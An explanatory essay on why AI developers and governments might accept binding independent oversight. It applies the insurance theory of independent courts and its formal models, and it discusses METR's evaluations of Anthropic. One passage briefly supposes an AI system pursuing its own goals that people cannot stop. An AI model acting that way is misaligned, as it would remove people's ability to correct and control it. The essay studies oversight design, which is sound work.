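# Why powerful actors might choose to create binding independent AI oversight

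## What binding independent oversight is, and why accepting it is puzzling

Courts, central banks and regulators limit what governments and companies may do, and governments often set up the bodies that limit them. Political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why, because an actor strong enough to create a check on itself is usually strong enough to do without one. The same question arises for advanced artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI models, and a few governments have power over those companies. Any of these companies or governments could help create an outside body with authority over its own conduct. One explanation from the study of courts, the insurance theory, is that power-holders accept a check when they expect a rival may one day replace them, because the check will then restrain the rival.

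### The puzzle

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the difficulty in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Civil Laws*, he argued that a sovereign who can make and repeal laws is not subject to them, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Hobbes wrote that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", since anyone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free.

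Rules that AI companies write for themselves have this problem. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, applies the point to what the developer Anthropic calls a constitution for its model, Claude. Anthropic writes the document, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure that would hold his successors to either.

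Hobbes's argument depends on a ruler being able to release himself from a commitment without penalty, but sometimes other people can impose one. England after 1688 is the usual example, and *The Enlightened Absolutists* retells it from the work of Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before then, the Crown often manipulated or broke the terms of its loans, and borrowing was expensive. Afterwards, the king could no longer release himself, because any major change to taxes or loan terms needed Parliament's assent, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove him.

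So a check can hold once it exists, if somebody else has the means to defend it, but this doesn't explain why a powerful actor would accept one. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) describes coming to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding, like Ulysses tying himself to the mast. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds the remark too stark but nearer the truth than his own earlier view. If Seip was even roughly right, a leading actor who supports an oversight body probably wants it to bind someone else.

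### What "binding" and "independent" mean

From here on, "oversight body" means an organisation with authority to inspect, judge or stop what an AI developer or government does with AI.

Oversight is **binding** if the overseen actor cannot ignore the overseer's decisions, or abolish the overseer, without consequences it finds unacceptable. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tapes of his White House conversations. He badly wanted to keep them, and the Court had no force of its own to take them, but he complied because open defiance would have harmed him more. How binding oversight is depends on how serious those consequences are, which can change. For example, a check that constrains a government with a thin majority may not constrain one with a large majority.

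The body is **independent** if the overseen actor does not control its appointments, dismissals, budget or findings. Nixon had appointed three of the eight justices who ruled against him, but he could not dismiss them or dictate their votes.

Oversight can be independent without being binding. *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton, 2012) distinguishes a judge's autonomy from her influence. She is autonomous if her decisions reflect her own view of the case. She has influence if the authorities also carry out those decisions when they would rather not. Influence therefore requires autonomy, but a government may ignore an autonomous judge. "Influence" is close to what "binding" means here. A research group has autonomy but lacks influence if it publishes exactly what it thinks of a new model and the developer releases the model anyway.

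A definition of independence must also specify whom the overseer is independent from. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, measure a regulator's independence from politicians separately from its independence from the companies it regulates. An AI agency whose director the president can dismiss at will might be wholly independent of developers and able to stop any of them, but it would not be a check on the president. That is a serious gap if people fear the president's own use of AI.

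### Formal and actual independence

An oversight body's formal (*de jure*) independence is what the legal text grants it, while its actual (*de facto*) independence is how free it is in practice. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) uses the terms "formal" and "actual" independence for regulators in Western Europe. The Soviet constitution of 1936 is a standard example of formal independence without actual independence. It declared judges independent and subject only to the law, while the party leadership was deciding the verdicts of political trials.

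Researchers can assess an agency's formal independence by reading its statute. The index that Gilardi and Maggetti describe scores the length of the agency head's term, who appoints and who can dismiss the head, whether politicians can overturn decisions, where the budget comes from, and which powers the agency holds. Assessing actual independence requires other evidence, such as how often staff move between the agency and the industry, whether nominations follow party lines, and whether the budget is large enough for the work.

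Formal independence and independence in practice can differ widely. Gilardi and Maggetti compared the two for 16 European regulators, measuring independence from elected politicians, and found a weak positive relationship that was not statistically significant. Differences in the legal text accounted for about 5% of the differences in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protections but little independence in practice. Sixteen agencies are too few to conclude that statutes don't matter. But Ríos-Figueroa and Staton found the same pattern in a study of courts with far wider coverage, where formal and actual measures correlated weakly at best and sometimes negatively. This may be partly because the formal measures did not agree well even with each other.

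Actual independence is also hard to observe. A court that avoids cases that would anger the government, and asks for little in the rest, will have a record of high compliance and little conflict. A powerful court's record might look the same. The history of an AI oversight body can be just as ambiguous. If the body has never blocked a release, perhaps developers met its standards in advance, or perhaps its staff expected to be punished for blocking one.

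### A scale of powers

An AI oversight body's powers could range from inspecting documents to imposing punishments. The table lists five levels of power, assuming that the developer cannot dissolve the body or revoke its powers.

| Power | What the body may do | Does it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| See information | Inspect models, training data, safety tests and internal discussions | No: there is no decision to obey |
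| Publish findings | Tell the public or a legislature what it found | No, though going ahead becomes more costly |
| Delay a release | Hold a model back for a fixed time pending review | Yes, for that time |
| Forbid a release | Hold a model back until the body is satisfied | Yes |
| Impose penalties | Fine or otherwise punish a violation | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain from the violation |

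*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes a body around the middle of this range. An external board of five to seven members would have a contractual right to see Anthropic's safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. It could delay any deployment by 90 days, on its own vote or on a petition from employees. Failing that, it could at least warn the public. A 90-day delay could erase most of a company's lead if its nearest competitor is a few months behind.

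The lower steps are more separate than they look, because an evaluator can see evidence without being free to publish it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

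Most voluntary arrangements fail to meet the table's assumption that the developer cannot take the power back. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. By the definition above, that means METR's oversight is not binding, whatever rights METR has in the meantime. An irrevocable right of inspection, even a modest one, binds a company more than a veto it can cancel next month.

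Gyges also disputes METR's independence, citing social ties between its staff and the AI companies, which METR itself discloses. The disagreement is partly about which standard of independence to use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges has in mind the stricter rules for accountants, under which having lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as a conflict.

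Penalties belong at the top of the scale because they help enforce the powers below them. Without them, a developer can miss a deadline for handing over documents, or release a model during a required delay, and suffer only some damage to its reputation. A small penalty may not be enough, because a rich company can treat it as a fee.

Some of the pressure for stronger powers comes from the people they would constrain. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) counts five in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which mostly concern information, but also a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A speed limit with the force of law would restrict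 what AI developers may do, so it is puzzling that the head of a leading developer would ask for one.

### Who must choose, and whom they fear

Four sorts of actor could accept or refuse such a check:

- **Frontier developers**, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can sign contracts with outside bodies, change their own corporate structure, or support legislation.
- **Governing parties** control the votes that would pass an oversight law, and those that would later repeal it.
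- **Heads of government** direct the agencies that use AI. Their interests can differ from their party's, because a successor may prosecute them personally.
- **States** deal with each other without any authority above them, so a check between them would have to rest on a treaty or on mutual inspection.

The leaders of an AI company may fear a colleague's power as well as a rival company's. *The Enlightened Absolutists* quotes a 2017 email to Elon Musk from Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, his fellow OpenAI founders. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could use artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across all areas) to create a dictatorship. For the same reason, they told him, OpenAI should not adopt a structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator.

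A developer may also fear its own government, which could take control of its models and use them to watch and suppress political opponents. Parties and heads of government may fear the domestic opponent who could win the next election. Both governments and developers worry about foreign states. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if careful companies declined to build the technology, authoritarian powers might simply end up with it.

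A check protects its creator from a rival only if it covers that rival, so the sort of check that could help depends on which rival the actor fears. A national statute covers domestic competitors but not a laboratory abroad. A contract between one company and its evaluators covers only that company. METR's presence in Anthropic's offices, for example, does not protect Anthropic against OpenAI, whose assessors work under their own protocols, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *The Enlightened Absolutists* suggests that a company could address this by promising to accept outside review with power to halt its work if and when its competitors accept the same.

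The essay also considers a third possible dictator besides a company or a government, an AI system that pursues its own goals and that people cannot stop. An oversight body might well reduce that danger. The insurance theory barely applies to it, though, because that theory concerns rivals who would inherit power and be bound by the same rules.

### The insurance answer

A ruling party that may lose the next election has a reason to accept independent judges. Its opponents could use an unchecked state to reverse its policies, shut it out of politics, or put its leaders on trial, and judges they cannot control would make that harder. The same judges will constrain the ruling party while it governs, but it may accept this as insurance. The trade is more attractive when losing power is more likely, the consequences of losing are worse, and the present constraint is lighter. A party that is sure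 of staying in power has little reason to make it. Stephenson (2003) models this argument formally in *When the Devil Turns …*, describing an independent judiciary as a way for competing parties to enforce mutual restraint. In the model, support for the judiciary lasts only if competition is close enough and the parties are risk-averse and forward-looking. Similarly, a leading AI developer or government might accept an oversight body because it could lose its lead and would want the new leader to be overseen too.

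Political insurance differs from commercial liability insurance for AI, in which a developer pays an insurance company to cover claims from people harmed by accidents or misuse involving the developer's products. Political insurance protects against the loss of power to a rival, and it works by limiting what the rival can then do rather than by paying out money. The two could overlap, since *The Enlightened Absolutists* mentions an insurer with audit rights as a possible enforcer of a company's commitments. Such an insurer would count as an oversight body if the company could neither dismiss it nor rewrite the contract alone. An insurance company that refuses a valid claim can expect to lose in court, but by the time political insurance is needed, the rival has taken power and may try to abolish the body that was supposed to provide the protection.

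## The insurance theory of independent courts and its formal models

The insurance theory grew out of an earlier theory about lobbying. In 1975 William Landes and Richard Posner, two American scholars of law and economics, asked why legislators would accept judges they could not control. They argued that independent judges make laws more valuable to the interest groups that lobby for them. An industry that gains $10 million a year from a law will give far more campaign support if the law will last ten years than if it will last two. If judges obey whoever is in office, the next government can have them interpret the law away without a vote to repeal it. Independent judges will enforce the original bargain, so legislators can get more campaign support for passing the law.

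Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, reports the main objection to Landes and Posner's argument: a later legislature can repeal the law, and it also controls the judges' salaries and budget. He thinks the argument works better for a legislature that wants to stop government agencies from disregarding its statutes. It is also doubtful that judges behave as the theory requires. According to Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, empirical studies tend not to find that courts interpret statutes as the politicians who passed them would have wanted. Landes and Posner's legislators might want independent judges even if they were certain of re-election, because lobbyists could fear that the same legislators would go back on the deal, so the theory is not specifically about protection from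 rivals.

In 1994, J. Mark Ramseyer, a scholar of Japanese law, argued that a governing party will prefer independent judges if it expects elections to continue but does not expect to keep winning them. Continued elections matter because a party that can cancel them has no successor to worry about. Ramseyer and Rasmusen apply this reasoning to Japan, where one party governed almost continuously for decades.

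Ginsburg applied the argument to the writing of constitutions, and developed it further in a 2003 book. In his two-stage game, drafters first choose the institutions and then fight an election whose result they cannot know in advance. A strong constitutional court will help the losers and hinder the winner. Drafters therefore choose judicial review (the power of courts to set aside laws that conflict with the constitution) if the probability of defeat, multiplied by the average loss from defeat, is greater than what he calls the agency costs of review. These are the losses drafters suffer when judges follow their own views. They are smaller if the drafters expect sympathetic judges, which makes a court more attractive.

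Ginsburg thinks a court is cheap insurance because it needs only a few judges, whereas a second legislative chamber, which might also protect the losers, costs much more to run. The protection need not be perfect to be worth having. It may even make a constitution possible, since a party that fears defeat might otherwise refuse to sign. As a side effect, he mentions that a well-protected party may campaign less hard, as an insured driver may take less care.

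### Mutual restraint as a repeated game

Ginsburg's drafters choose once, but whoever is in power must then decide, year after year, whether to obey the court. Stephenson explains why they might. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Two parties compete in one election after another, and each has some chance of winning every time.
2. The winner would like to push policy all the way to its own ideal, but the court rules out the extremes.
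3. The government decides whether to obey. The court has no means of forcing it.
4. If the government obeys, its rival will obey when its own turn comes. If the government defies the court, the rival will do the same.
5. The government therefore compares what it would gain by defying the court now with what it would suffer later under a rival free to do as it liked.

The court helps here mostly by providing information. Two parties could in principle restrain themselves without judges, but each would be tempted to excuse its own conduct and to see violations in the other's. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, notes that judicial review gives both parties the same understanding of what counts as a violation.

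An example with invented numbers shows where Stephenson's conditions come from. Policy lies on a line from 0 to 1, and one party wants 0 while the other wants 1. Each party's satisfaction is 1 minus the square of the distance between policy and its ideal. Squaring the distance represents risk aversion by making large defeats disproportionately bad. Without a court, a party's satisfaction is 1 in government and 0 in opposition. If a court keeps policy between 0.25 and 0.75 and both parties obey, a party's satisfaction is about 0.94 in government and 0.44 in opposition. Obeying the court therefore lowers the governing party's satisfaction by about 0.06 and raises the opposition's by about 0.44.

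How much a party gains from this arrangement depends on how competitive elections are. A party that wins half of all elections gains about 0.19 per period on average. A party that wins 85% of them gains only about 0.01, and one that wins 90% does worse than it would without the court. Both parties benefit only if each wins at least one election in eight.

Obeying a court takes patience, because a party gives something up now and benefits later. A party that wins half the time will obey as long as it values each period at least a quarter as much as the one before. A party that wins 85% of the time has so little to gain from obeying that it must value each period at least 83% as much as the one before. An impatient government, or one that doubts it will exist in ten years, may defy the court even in a competitive system.

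**Risk aversion.** If satisfaction falls in proportion to distance, obedience lowers a party's satisfaction by 0.25 in government and raises it by 0.25 in opposition, so one party's gain from restraint is the other's loss. A party that wins half the time gains nothing overall in the long run and has no reason to accept the loss today. A party that wins more often has even less reason, so the arrangement collapses.

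Ginsburg, by contrast, says his theory does not need risk aversion in the strict sense. He gives the example of a risk-averse party that would rather govern for one year with certainty than have a one-in-four chance of governing for four. He argues that even a party indifferent between the two will value judicial review if it is more likely than not to be out of power. This is enough to explain a single decision by a pessimistic party, but not Stephenson's arrangement, which has to keep suiting both parties, because they cannot both expect to lose most of the time.

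**Moderate judges.** Suppose the judges favour the party that wants 0 and allow only policies between 0 and 0.5. That party gives up nothing when it governs. Its rival gives up 0.25 whenever it governs and gets no protection in opposition, because the court allows a policy of 0. The rival will therefore defy the court at the first opportunity.

This last condition is in tension with Ginsburg's point about loyalty. Loyal judges make a court more attractive to the party that creates it, but they also give the other party less reason to keep it. If a party fills the bench with allies before leaving office, its successor may get rid of the court, and the party would lose the protection it wanted.

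Levinson suggests that some American history fits the model. Republicans attacked the Supreme Court after the Civil War, when they were secure in Congress, and Democrats did so in the 1930s, when they were secure. In recent decades the two parties have alternated in power frequently, which may have made politicians more willing to let the Court have the last word. He offers this as a hypothesis, and a few episodes from one country could fit several other explanations.

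### How much a leader should pay

The repeated game shows when two parties can keep a court going, but it does not distinguish between countries where defeated leaders go into opposition and countries where they go to prison. In *Supplemental information for “The Demand for Insurance”* (2025), Epperly and Zeng model a single leader's decision and include the danger of prison.

The leader chooses whether to have independent courts, then either stays in office, leaves unpunished, or leaves and is punished with prison, exile or death. Let *l* be the chance of losing office and *r* the risk of punishment for a leader who loses it. Independent courts reduce that risk to *kr*, where *k* is less than 1. The leader values staying in office at 1, leaving unpunished at *u(y)*, which is between 0 and 1, and being punished at 0.

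| Outcome | Value to the leader | Chance with independent courts | Chance without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in office | 1 | 1 − l | 1 − l |
| Leaves unpunished | u(y) | l × (1 − kr) | l × (1 − r) |
| Leaves and is punished | 0 | l × kr | l × r |

Independent courts also cost the leader a premium, *c*, whatever happens. To find the leader's expected payoff, multiply each value by its chance and add up the results:

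With independent courts: (1 − l) + l × (1 − kr) × u(y) − c

Without them: (1 − l) + l × (1 − r) × u(y)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the chance of staying in office, which is the same in both. What remains is l × r × (1 − k) × u(y) − c. Independence therefore pays when

**l × r × (1 − k) × u(y) > c**

The demand for insurance is *l × r*, the probability of losing power multiplied by the risk of serious harm if that happens. *(1 − k)* is the share of that risk the courts remove, and *u(y)* is the value of what they save.

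Suppose that half of defeated leaders are punished (r = 0.5), that independent courts would prevent four-fifths of those punishments (k = 0.2), that leaving office unpunished is worth 0.7, and that the premium is 0.1. A party with a 60% chance of losing office gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168 from independent courts, more than the premium, so it insures. A party with a 20% chance of losing gains 0.056, so it does not. A party breaks even when its chance of losing is about 36%.

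Because the terms multiply, a high value of one cannot make up for a value of zero in another. A leader who would certainly go to prison after losing office, but who cannot lose it, has no use for the insurance. A leader who will certainly lose office but then retire in comfort has no use for it either. Many earlier studies of the theory measured only how competitive elections were, so they counted leaders of this second kind as having a strong demand for insurance. Epperly and Zeng find that the product of the two factors helps predict how independent courts are in practice.

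Leaders gain less from independent courts when they place little value on a peaceful exit. A leader who finds life out of office almost as bad as prison, with *u(y)* at 0.2 instead of 0.7, gains only 0.048 from the courts even with a 60% chance of losing. Such a leader would do better to spend the effort on staying in power.

The model assumes that independent courts do not change the chance of losing office. This is a strong assumption, because a government with compliant judges can disqualify opponents, close newspapers and rig electoral boundaries, and independent judges might stop it. In the example, the party with a 60% chance of losing is 0.068 better off after subtracting the premium. That advantage would disappear if independent courts raised its chance of losing to about 78%. So for a government that depends on manipulating elections, the premium may be much higher than the inconvenience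 of losing some court cases.

Multiplying probability by severity can also give a small chance of disaster the same weight as a large chance of something milder. Epperly and Zeng cite experimental evidence that people demand less insurance against unlikely but severe losses than against likely but mild ones. If politicians are similar, a party facing a remote risk of catastrophe may leave itself unprotected even when, by the formula, it should insure.

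### Protecting power, policy and people

Punishment is not the only thing a defeated party has to fear. Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish three kinds of insurance, according to what the creator wants to protect:

- **Power insurance** keeps a defeated party in the contest. It includes protection for the party's right to organise, campaign, hold seats and win again.
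- **Policy insurance** makes it harder for successors to reverse the party's laws and programmes.
- **Personal insurance** protects former leaders, and perhaps their families and allies, from politically motivated prosecution or worse.

Levinson describes an American example of policy insurance that did not rely on courts alone. In 1946 Democrats in Congress expected to lose the presidency soon. On one well-known interpretation, they passed the Administrative Procedure Act because its procedural rules would make it harder for a Republican administration to undo what federal agencies had done under the New Deal.

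The three kinds require different checks. A former president afraid of prison needs honest criminal courts. A party afraid of permanent exclusion needs someone to protect elections, and may care little whether its tax law survives. Members of the same party can therefore want different protections. A leader might trade away the party's electoral safeguards for personal immunity, while ambitious younger members would much rather keep the safeguards.

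Epperly and Zeng's formula concerns personal insurance. It can also represent policy and power insurance if "punishment" is redefined as the loss of a policy or of the right to compete. But it then understates the value of power insurance, because the model ends when the leader leaves office, while a party that can still compete in fair elections might return to power.

### Other reasons to want independent courts

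Governments may also create independent courts for reasons that have little to do with losing office. In *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, Hirschl (2004) accepts that the insurance theory explains a good deal about new democracies, where nobody knows who will win, but he thinks it is too narrow elsewhere because it reduces politics to competition between parties. One of his examples is Israel's 1992 reform, which gave some rights constitutional protection. Its supporters included legislators from the governing Likud party, its main rival Labour, and the smaller left-wing party Meretz.

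Hirschl argues that established elites move decisions to the courts when groups they used to exclude are gaining influence in parliament, which he calls hegemonic preservation. Business leaders may support this move because constitutional rights tend to protect property and limit regulation, and judges may support it because they want more influence. He expects this to happen when the courts have a reputation for impartiality, the elites largely control judicial appointments, and judges' decisions predictably match the elites' preferences.

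The Israeli coalition is less of a problem for the insurance theory than Hirschl suggests, because Stephenson would expect two parties that alternate in office to support a court together. Hirschl and Stephenson disagree more sharply about the judges. Hirschl's elites want judges who will reliably take their side, whereas Stephenson's parties need judges whom both sides can accept. A court is not independent of its creators if they still control its appointments, even if its rulings anger everyone else.

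Another explanation is that rulers accept independent courts to make their promises to lenders credible. In North and Weingast's English case, the benefit was cheaper borrowing while the ruler was still in power, so even a king who did not fear losing his throne had a reason to accept them. Hirschl objects that prosperous democracies reassured investors long before they adopted judicial review, so the theory does not explain when they adopted it.

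Ginsburg shows how evidence could distinguish between insurance and commitment as explanations for the courts that parties create when they negotiate a constitution. If courts exist to make promises believable, demand for them should rise with the size of the largest party, because the smaller parties fear that it will win and ignore them. If courts are insurance, a larger dominant party should mean weaker courts, because that party expects to govern and doesn't want to be constrained.

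Courts can also take the blame for decisions that politicians would rather avoid. Hirschl mentions abortion in the United States and the question of who counts as a Jew in Israel. Levinson says President Eisenhower probably benefited when the Supreme Court took on school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, because this moved much of the burden of ending segregation away from him. The tactic can fail. Democrats had much less success before the Civil War when they tried to defuse the question of slavery in the western territories, which threatened their party, by leaving it to the Court.

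A secure national majority may also use judges to impose its policies on regions that resist them. Levinson cites the Supreme Court's decisions against the southern states in the 1950s and 1960s. A government can use courts to learn about misconduct by its own officials, since citizens harmed by it will sue.

The creator gets all these benefits while in office, so they reduce the premium. In the worked example, a benefit of 0.05 would cut the premium in half, and the party with only a 20% chance of losing would then gain slightly from independent courts. A secure government that tolerates independent judges is therefore not necessarily a counterexample to the insurance theory. But these benefits make the theory harder to test, because researchers have no good way to measure the premium and usually treat it as constant.

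### Why a rival would leave the court alone

The formula assumes that the court still works after its creator has lost power. If it might not, the benefit has to be multiplied by the probability that the court survives. In the example, an even chance of survival reduces the benefit to the party with a 60% chance of losing from 0.168 to 0.084. This is less than the premium of 0.1, so the party should no longer insure. It should insure only if it thinks the court's chance of survival is at least about 60%.

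Levinson's main objection is that theories of political commitment often take the court's survival for granted. In these theories, today's rulers typically hand some authority to people who share their interests and will keep that authority for longer. But a new majority strong enough to overturn a policy may also be strong enough to remove the court that protects it. He argues that calling the court an "institution" does not explain its survival, because social scientists use that word for arrangements that last without explaining why they do. He asks why, in Hirschl's theory, the new majority would tolerate a hostile court that still represents the old elite.

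Judicial insurance sometimes fails. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalists tried to entrench themselves in the judiciary before Thomas Jefferson's Republicans took over. The Republicans repealed the Federalists' Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges, and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission. The Federalists had good reason to want insurance, but they acted late and relied on judges from their own party.

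Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, similarly concludes that judges today can declare an attack on their court unlawful but depend on the attackers to comply. Sometimes the attackers do not need to break a rule. The constitutions of Arizona and Georgia did not fix an exact number of supreme court judges, so in 2016 Republican-controlled legislatures in both states added seats.

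Ginsburg answers that constitutions are hard to amend, and that manipulating a constitutional court is politically damaging. This is often true, but it doesn't explain who creates these obstacles and penalties, or why they do so. Levinson himself collects several possible answers.

One reason a new government might leave the court in place is that it is in a repeated game and also expects to lose power some day. This works well between parties that alternate in power but badly against a rival that expects to stay for good, which may also be the most dangerous kind. Suppose a moderate rival has a 50% chance of punishing its predecessors and an 80% chance of leaving the court intact, while an extreme rival has a 90% chance of punishing them and only a 30% chance of leaving the court intact. With the other numbers unchanged, independent courts are worth about 0.13 against the moderate rival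 and 0.09 against the extreme one. They are therefore worth the premium of 0.1 only if the party expects the moderate rival, even though it has much more to fear from the extreme one.

The need to coordinate gives even bitter opponents a reason to keep a court. When the Supreme Court settled the disputed 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, the two sides disagreed intensely about the merits, but both had an interest in a peaceful settlement. The worse the alternative to a settlement, the more unfavorable a ruling each side will accept. A group that thinks it can win the fight outright has less reason to accept the court's decision.

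Courts also tend to gain support over time. Parties, lawyers and campaign groups learn to work through a court, and would lose the benefit of that effort if someone replaced it. Some arrangements also create their own supporters, as Social Security did among Americans who receive its payments. This support is weak at first and usually grows, so a court is most vulnerable when it is new. This is a problem for the insurance theory, because a government may become interested in independent courts only when it is about to lose power, which leaves little time for this support to grow. Versteeg argues that judges can do little once a sustained attack has begun, but may be able to make one less likely by ensuring beforehand that people across the political system value their court.

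Finally, people may judge a court by everything it is likely to do, and so accept some decisions they hate. In 1937, after a landslide re-election, President Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding justices to a Supreme Court that kept striking down his economic programme. The proposal failed. Some progressive Democrats opposed it, Levinson writes, because they expected independent judges to protect rights they valued, such as freedom of speech and religion. Senator Henry Ashurst said that even many of Roosevelt's believers were "haunted by the terrible fear" of what some future president might do. Their party dominated Congress and was unlikely to lose it soon, so on a simple reading of the theory they had almost no demand for insurance.

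## Cross-national statistical tests of the theory

The Democrats who resisted Roosevelt's plan defended a court they seemed to have little need for, but one episode can't show how governments usually behave. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries. Some have studied when governments create constitutional courts, and others have studied how independent judges are in practice. These questions need separate evidence because formal and actual independence are only weakly related. As Ginsburg and Versteeg note in *Models of Constitutional Review*, nearly three-quarters of the constitutions in force provide for constitutional review, including those of many non-democracies.

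### When governments create constitutional courts

Ginsburg ran an early test on the constitutional courts of 18 post-communist countries. He measured the leading party's dominance by its lead in seats over the second-largest party or bloc. He used regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes on average when another does, to relate this lead to the number of judges on each court, the length of their terms, and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases before the court.

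All three relationships ran in the direction the insurance theory predicts, with weaker courts where the lead was larger. The opposite would be expected if courts served to make promises believable. In his data, a lead ten percentage points larger went with about one fewer judge. That relationship was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so strong, and so was the relationship with an index of all three features. The separate relationships with terms and access were not significant.

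This evidence is thin. The clearest result concerns the number of judges, which is a doubtful sign of independence because adding seats is also a way to take over a court. Ginsburg had to assign a length to life terms, and somewhat arbitrarily chose eleven years, the longest fixed term in the data. Most of these countries had been one-party states before they wrote their constitutions, so he generally measured the leading party's margin in the first election afterwards. That works only if the drafters could roughly predict the result, which fits poorly with a theory about drafters who are uncertain.

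Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, used far more data, covering 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They again measured competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties. Their fixed-effects spatial lag model compares each country with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything about it that never changes, such as its colonial past. The model also lets a country's choice depend on what other countries have done. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove the adoption of constitutional review, but no general evidence that federalism, ideas or international norms did.

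Kim and Nolette (2023), in *The Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts*, reached a different conclusion. They studied only specialised constitutional courts, which alone can strike down laws, as in the system Hans Kelsen designed for Austria. (In the American system, ordinary courts have that power.) Using data on 172 countries and 80 adoptions between 1947 and 2019, they estimated what raised or lowered the rate at which countries without such a court created one.

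The rate was 83% lower in common-law countries, whose legal systems fit less easily with a separate constitutional court. It was about 20 times higher after the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had promoted such a court in the country. The second figure may well overstate the Commission's influence, because governments often ask for its help. Kim and Nolette also count its opinion on a draft law founding a constitutional court as promotion, although a government with a draft law has probably already decided to create the court. They tried to correct for this statistically and still found a strong association.

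Their electoral variable, the same gap in seats, did much worse. In the main analysis it had the predicted sign but was not significant. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a country with a one-party legislature creates a court at about two-thirds the rate of a country with two evenly matched parties, but the margin of error runs from less than a third of the evenly matched country's rate to almost one and a half times it. Kim and Nolette then dated adoption from the text of the constitution, as Ginsburg and Versteeg had done, rather than from the year the court opened. The result became significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with dominant parties more likely to adopt a court. They also found an error in the earlier data, which dated South Korea's constitutional court from 1948 instead of 1988.

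This weakens the case that electoral competition leads to constitutional courts, but there are reasons not to abandon it:

- A common-law country whose ordinary courts can strike down laws counts as a non-adopter in this study, though its opposition parties may be just as well insured.
- The analysis controls for recent transitions to democracy, which roughly quadrupled the rate of adoption. Few parties can be sure of winning at such a time, so the variable for transitions may absorb some of the effect the theory predicts.
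- One-party states get the maximum score for party dominance, so the electoral variable partly measures the difference between dictatorship and democracy, rather than how close elections are.

One plausible reading is that competition affects whether a country protects its losers, while legal tradition and foreign advice largely determine how.

### Competition and independence in practice

Most other tests look at actual judicial independence, because a court that is independent only on paper protects nobody. Stephenson published a preliminary test alongside his model of mutual restraint and reported support for the idea that competition and independence go together. His test compared countries with one another rather than following them over time, and Epperly and Zeng object that it mixed autocracies with democracies. Rich, long-established democracies tend to have both competitive elections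 and independent judges, so in a comparison between countries, the effects of wealth or a long democratic history can easily look like effects of competition.

Aydın (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, compared 97 democracies and found that the effect of political competition depended on how developed the democracy was. More intense competition went with more independent courts in advanced democracies but less independent courts in developing ones. Popova (2010), in *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, argues that competition can reduce independence because a government in a close race gains more from obedient judges and has more court cases whose outcomes matter to it.

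If that is right, the theory fails in many of the countries where losing power is most dangerous. This failure is compatible with the insurance model, because a government that relies on compliant judges to win elections gives up more by making courts independent, and it needs the judges' help most when the race is close.

Randazzo, Gibler and Reid (2016), in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, widened the sample to about 145 countries, including autocracies, over 40 years. They also found that the effect of competition depended on the type of regime and on how ethnically divided the country was, since ethnic divisions make challenges to the government more likely. They agree with earlier research that the insurance theory does not adequately explain judicial independence until a country democratises.

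By contrast, Epperly's doctoral dissertation, *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, found that competition had a much greater effect on judicial independence in non-democracies than in democracies, both worldwide and among post-communist countries. He argues that losing office is far more dangerous in a non-democracy, so a ruler who faces a real electoral challenge has more reason to want independent courts as insurance.

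Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers distinguish democracies from autocracies. Many countries hold elections that the opposition could win but that are not fair, and such a country may count as a democracy in one dataset and an autocracy in another. In *(Re)examining the insurance model of judicial independence across democracies*, Epperly argues that the definition of democracy is especially important in tests of this theory. Popova's "electoral democracies" could be quite similar to some of Epperly's non-democracies. If so, the two findings conflict directly.

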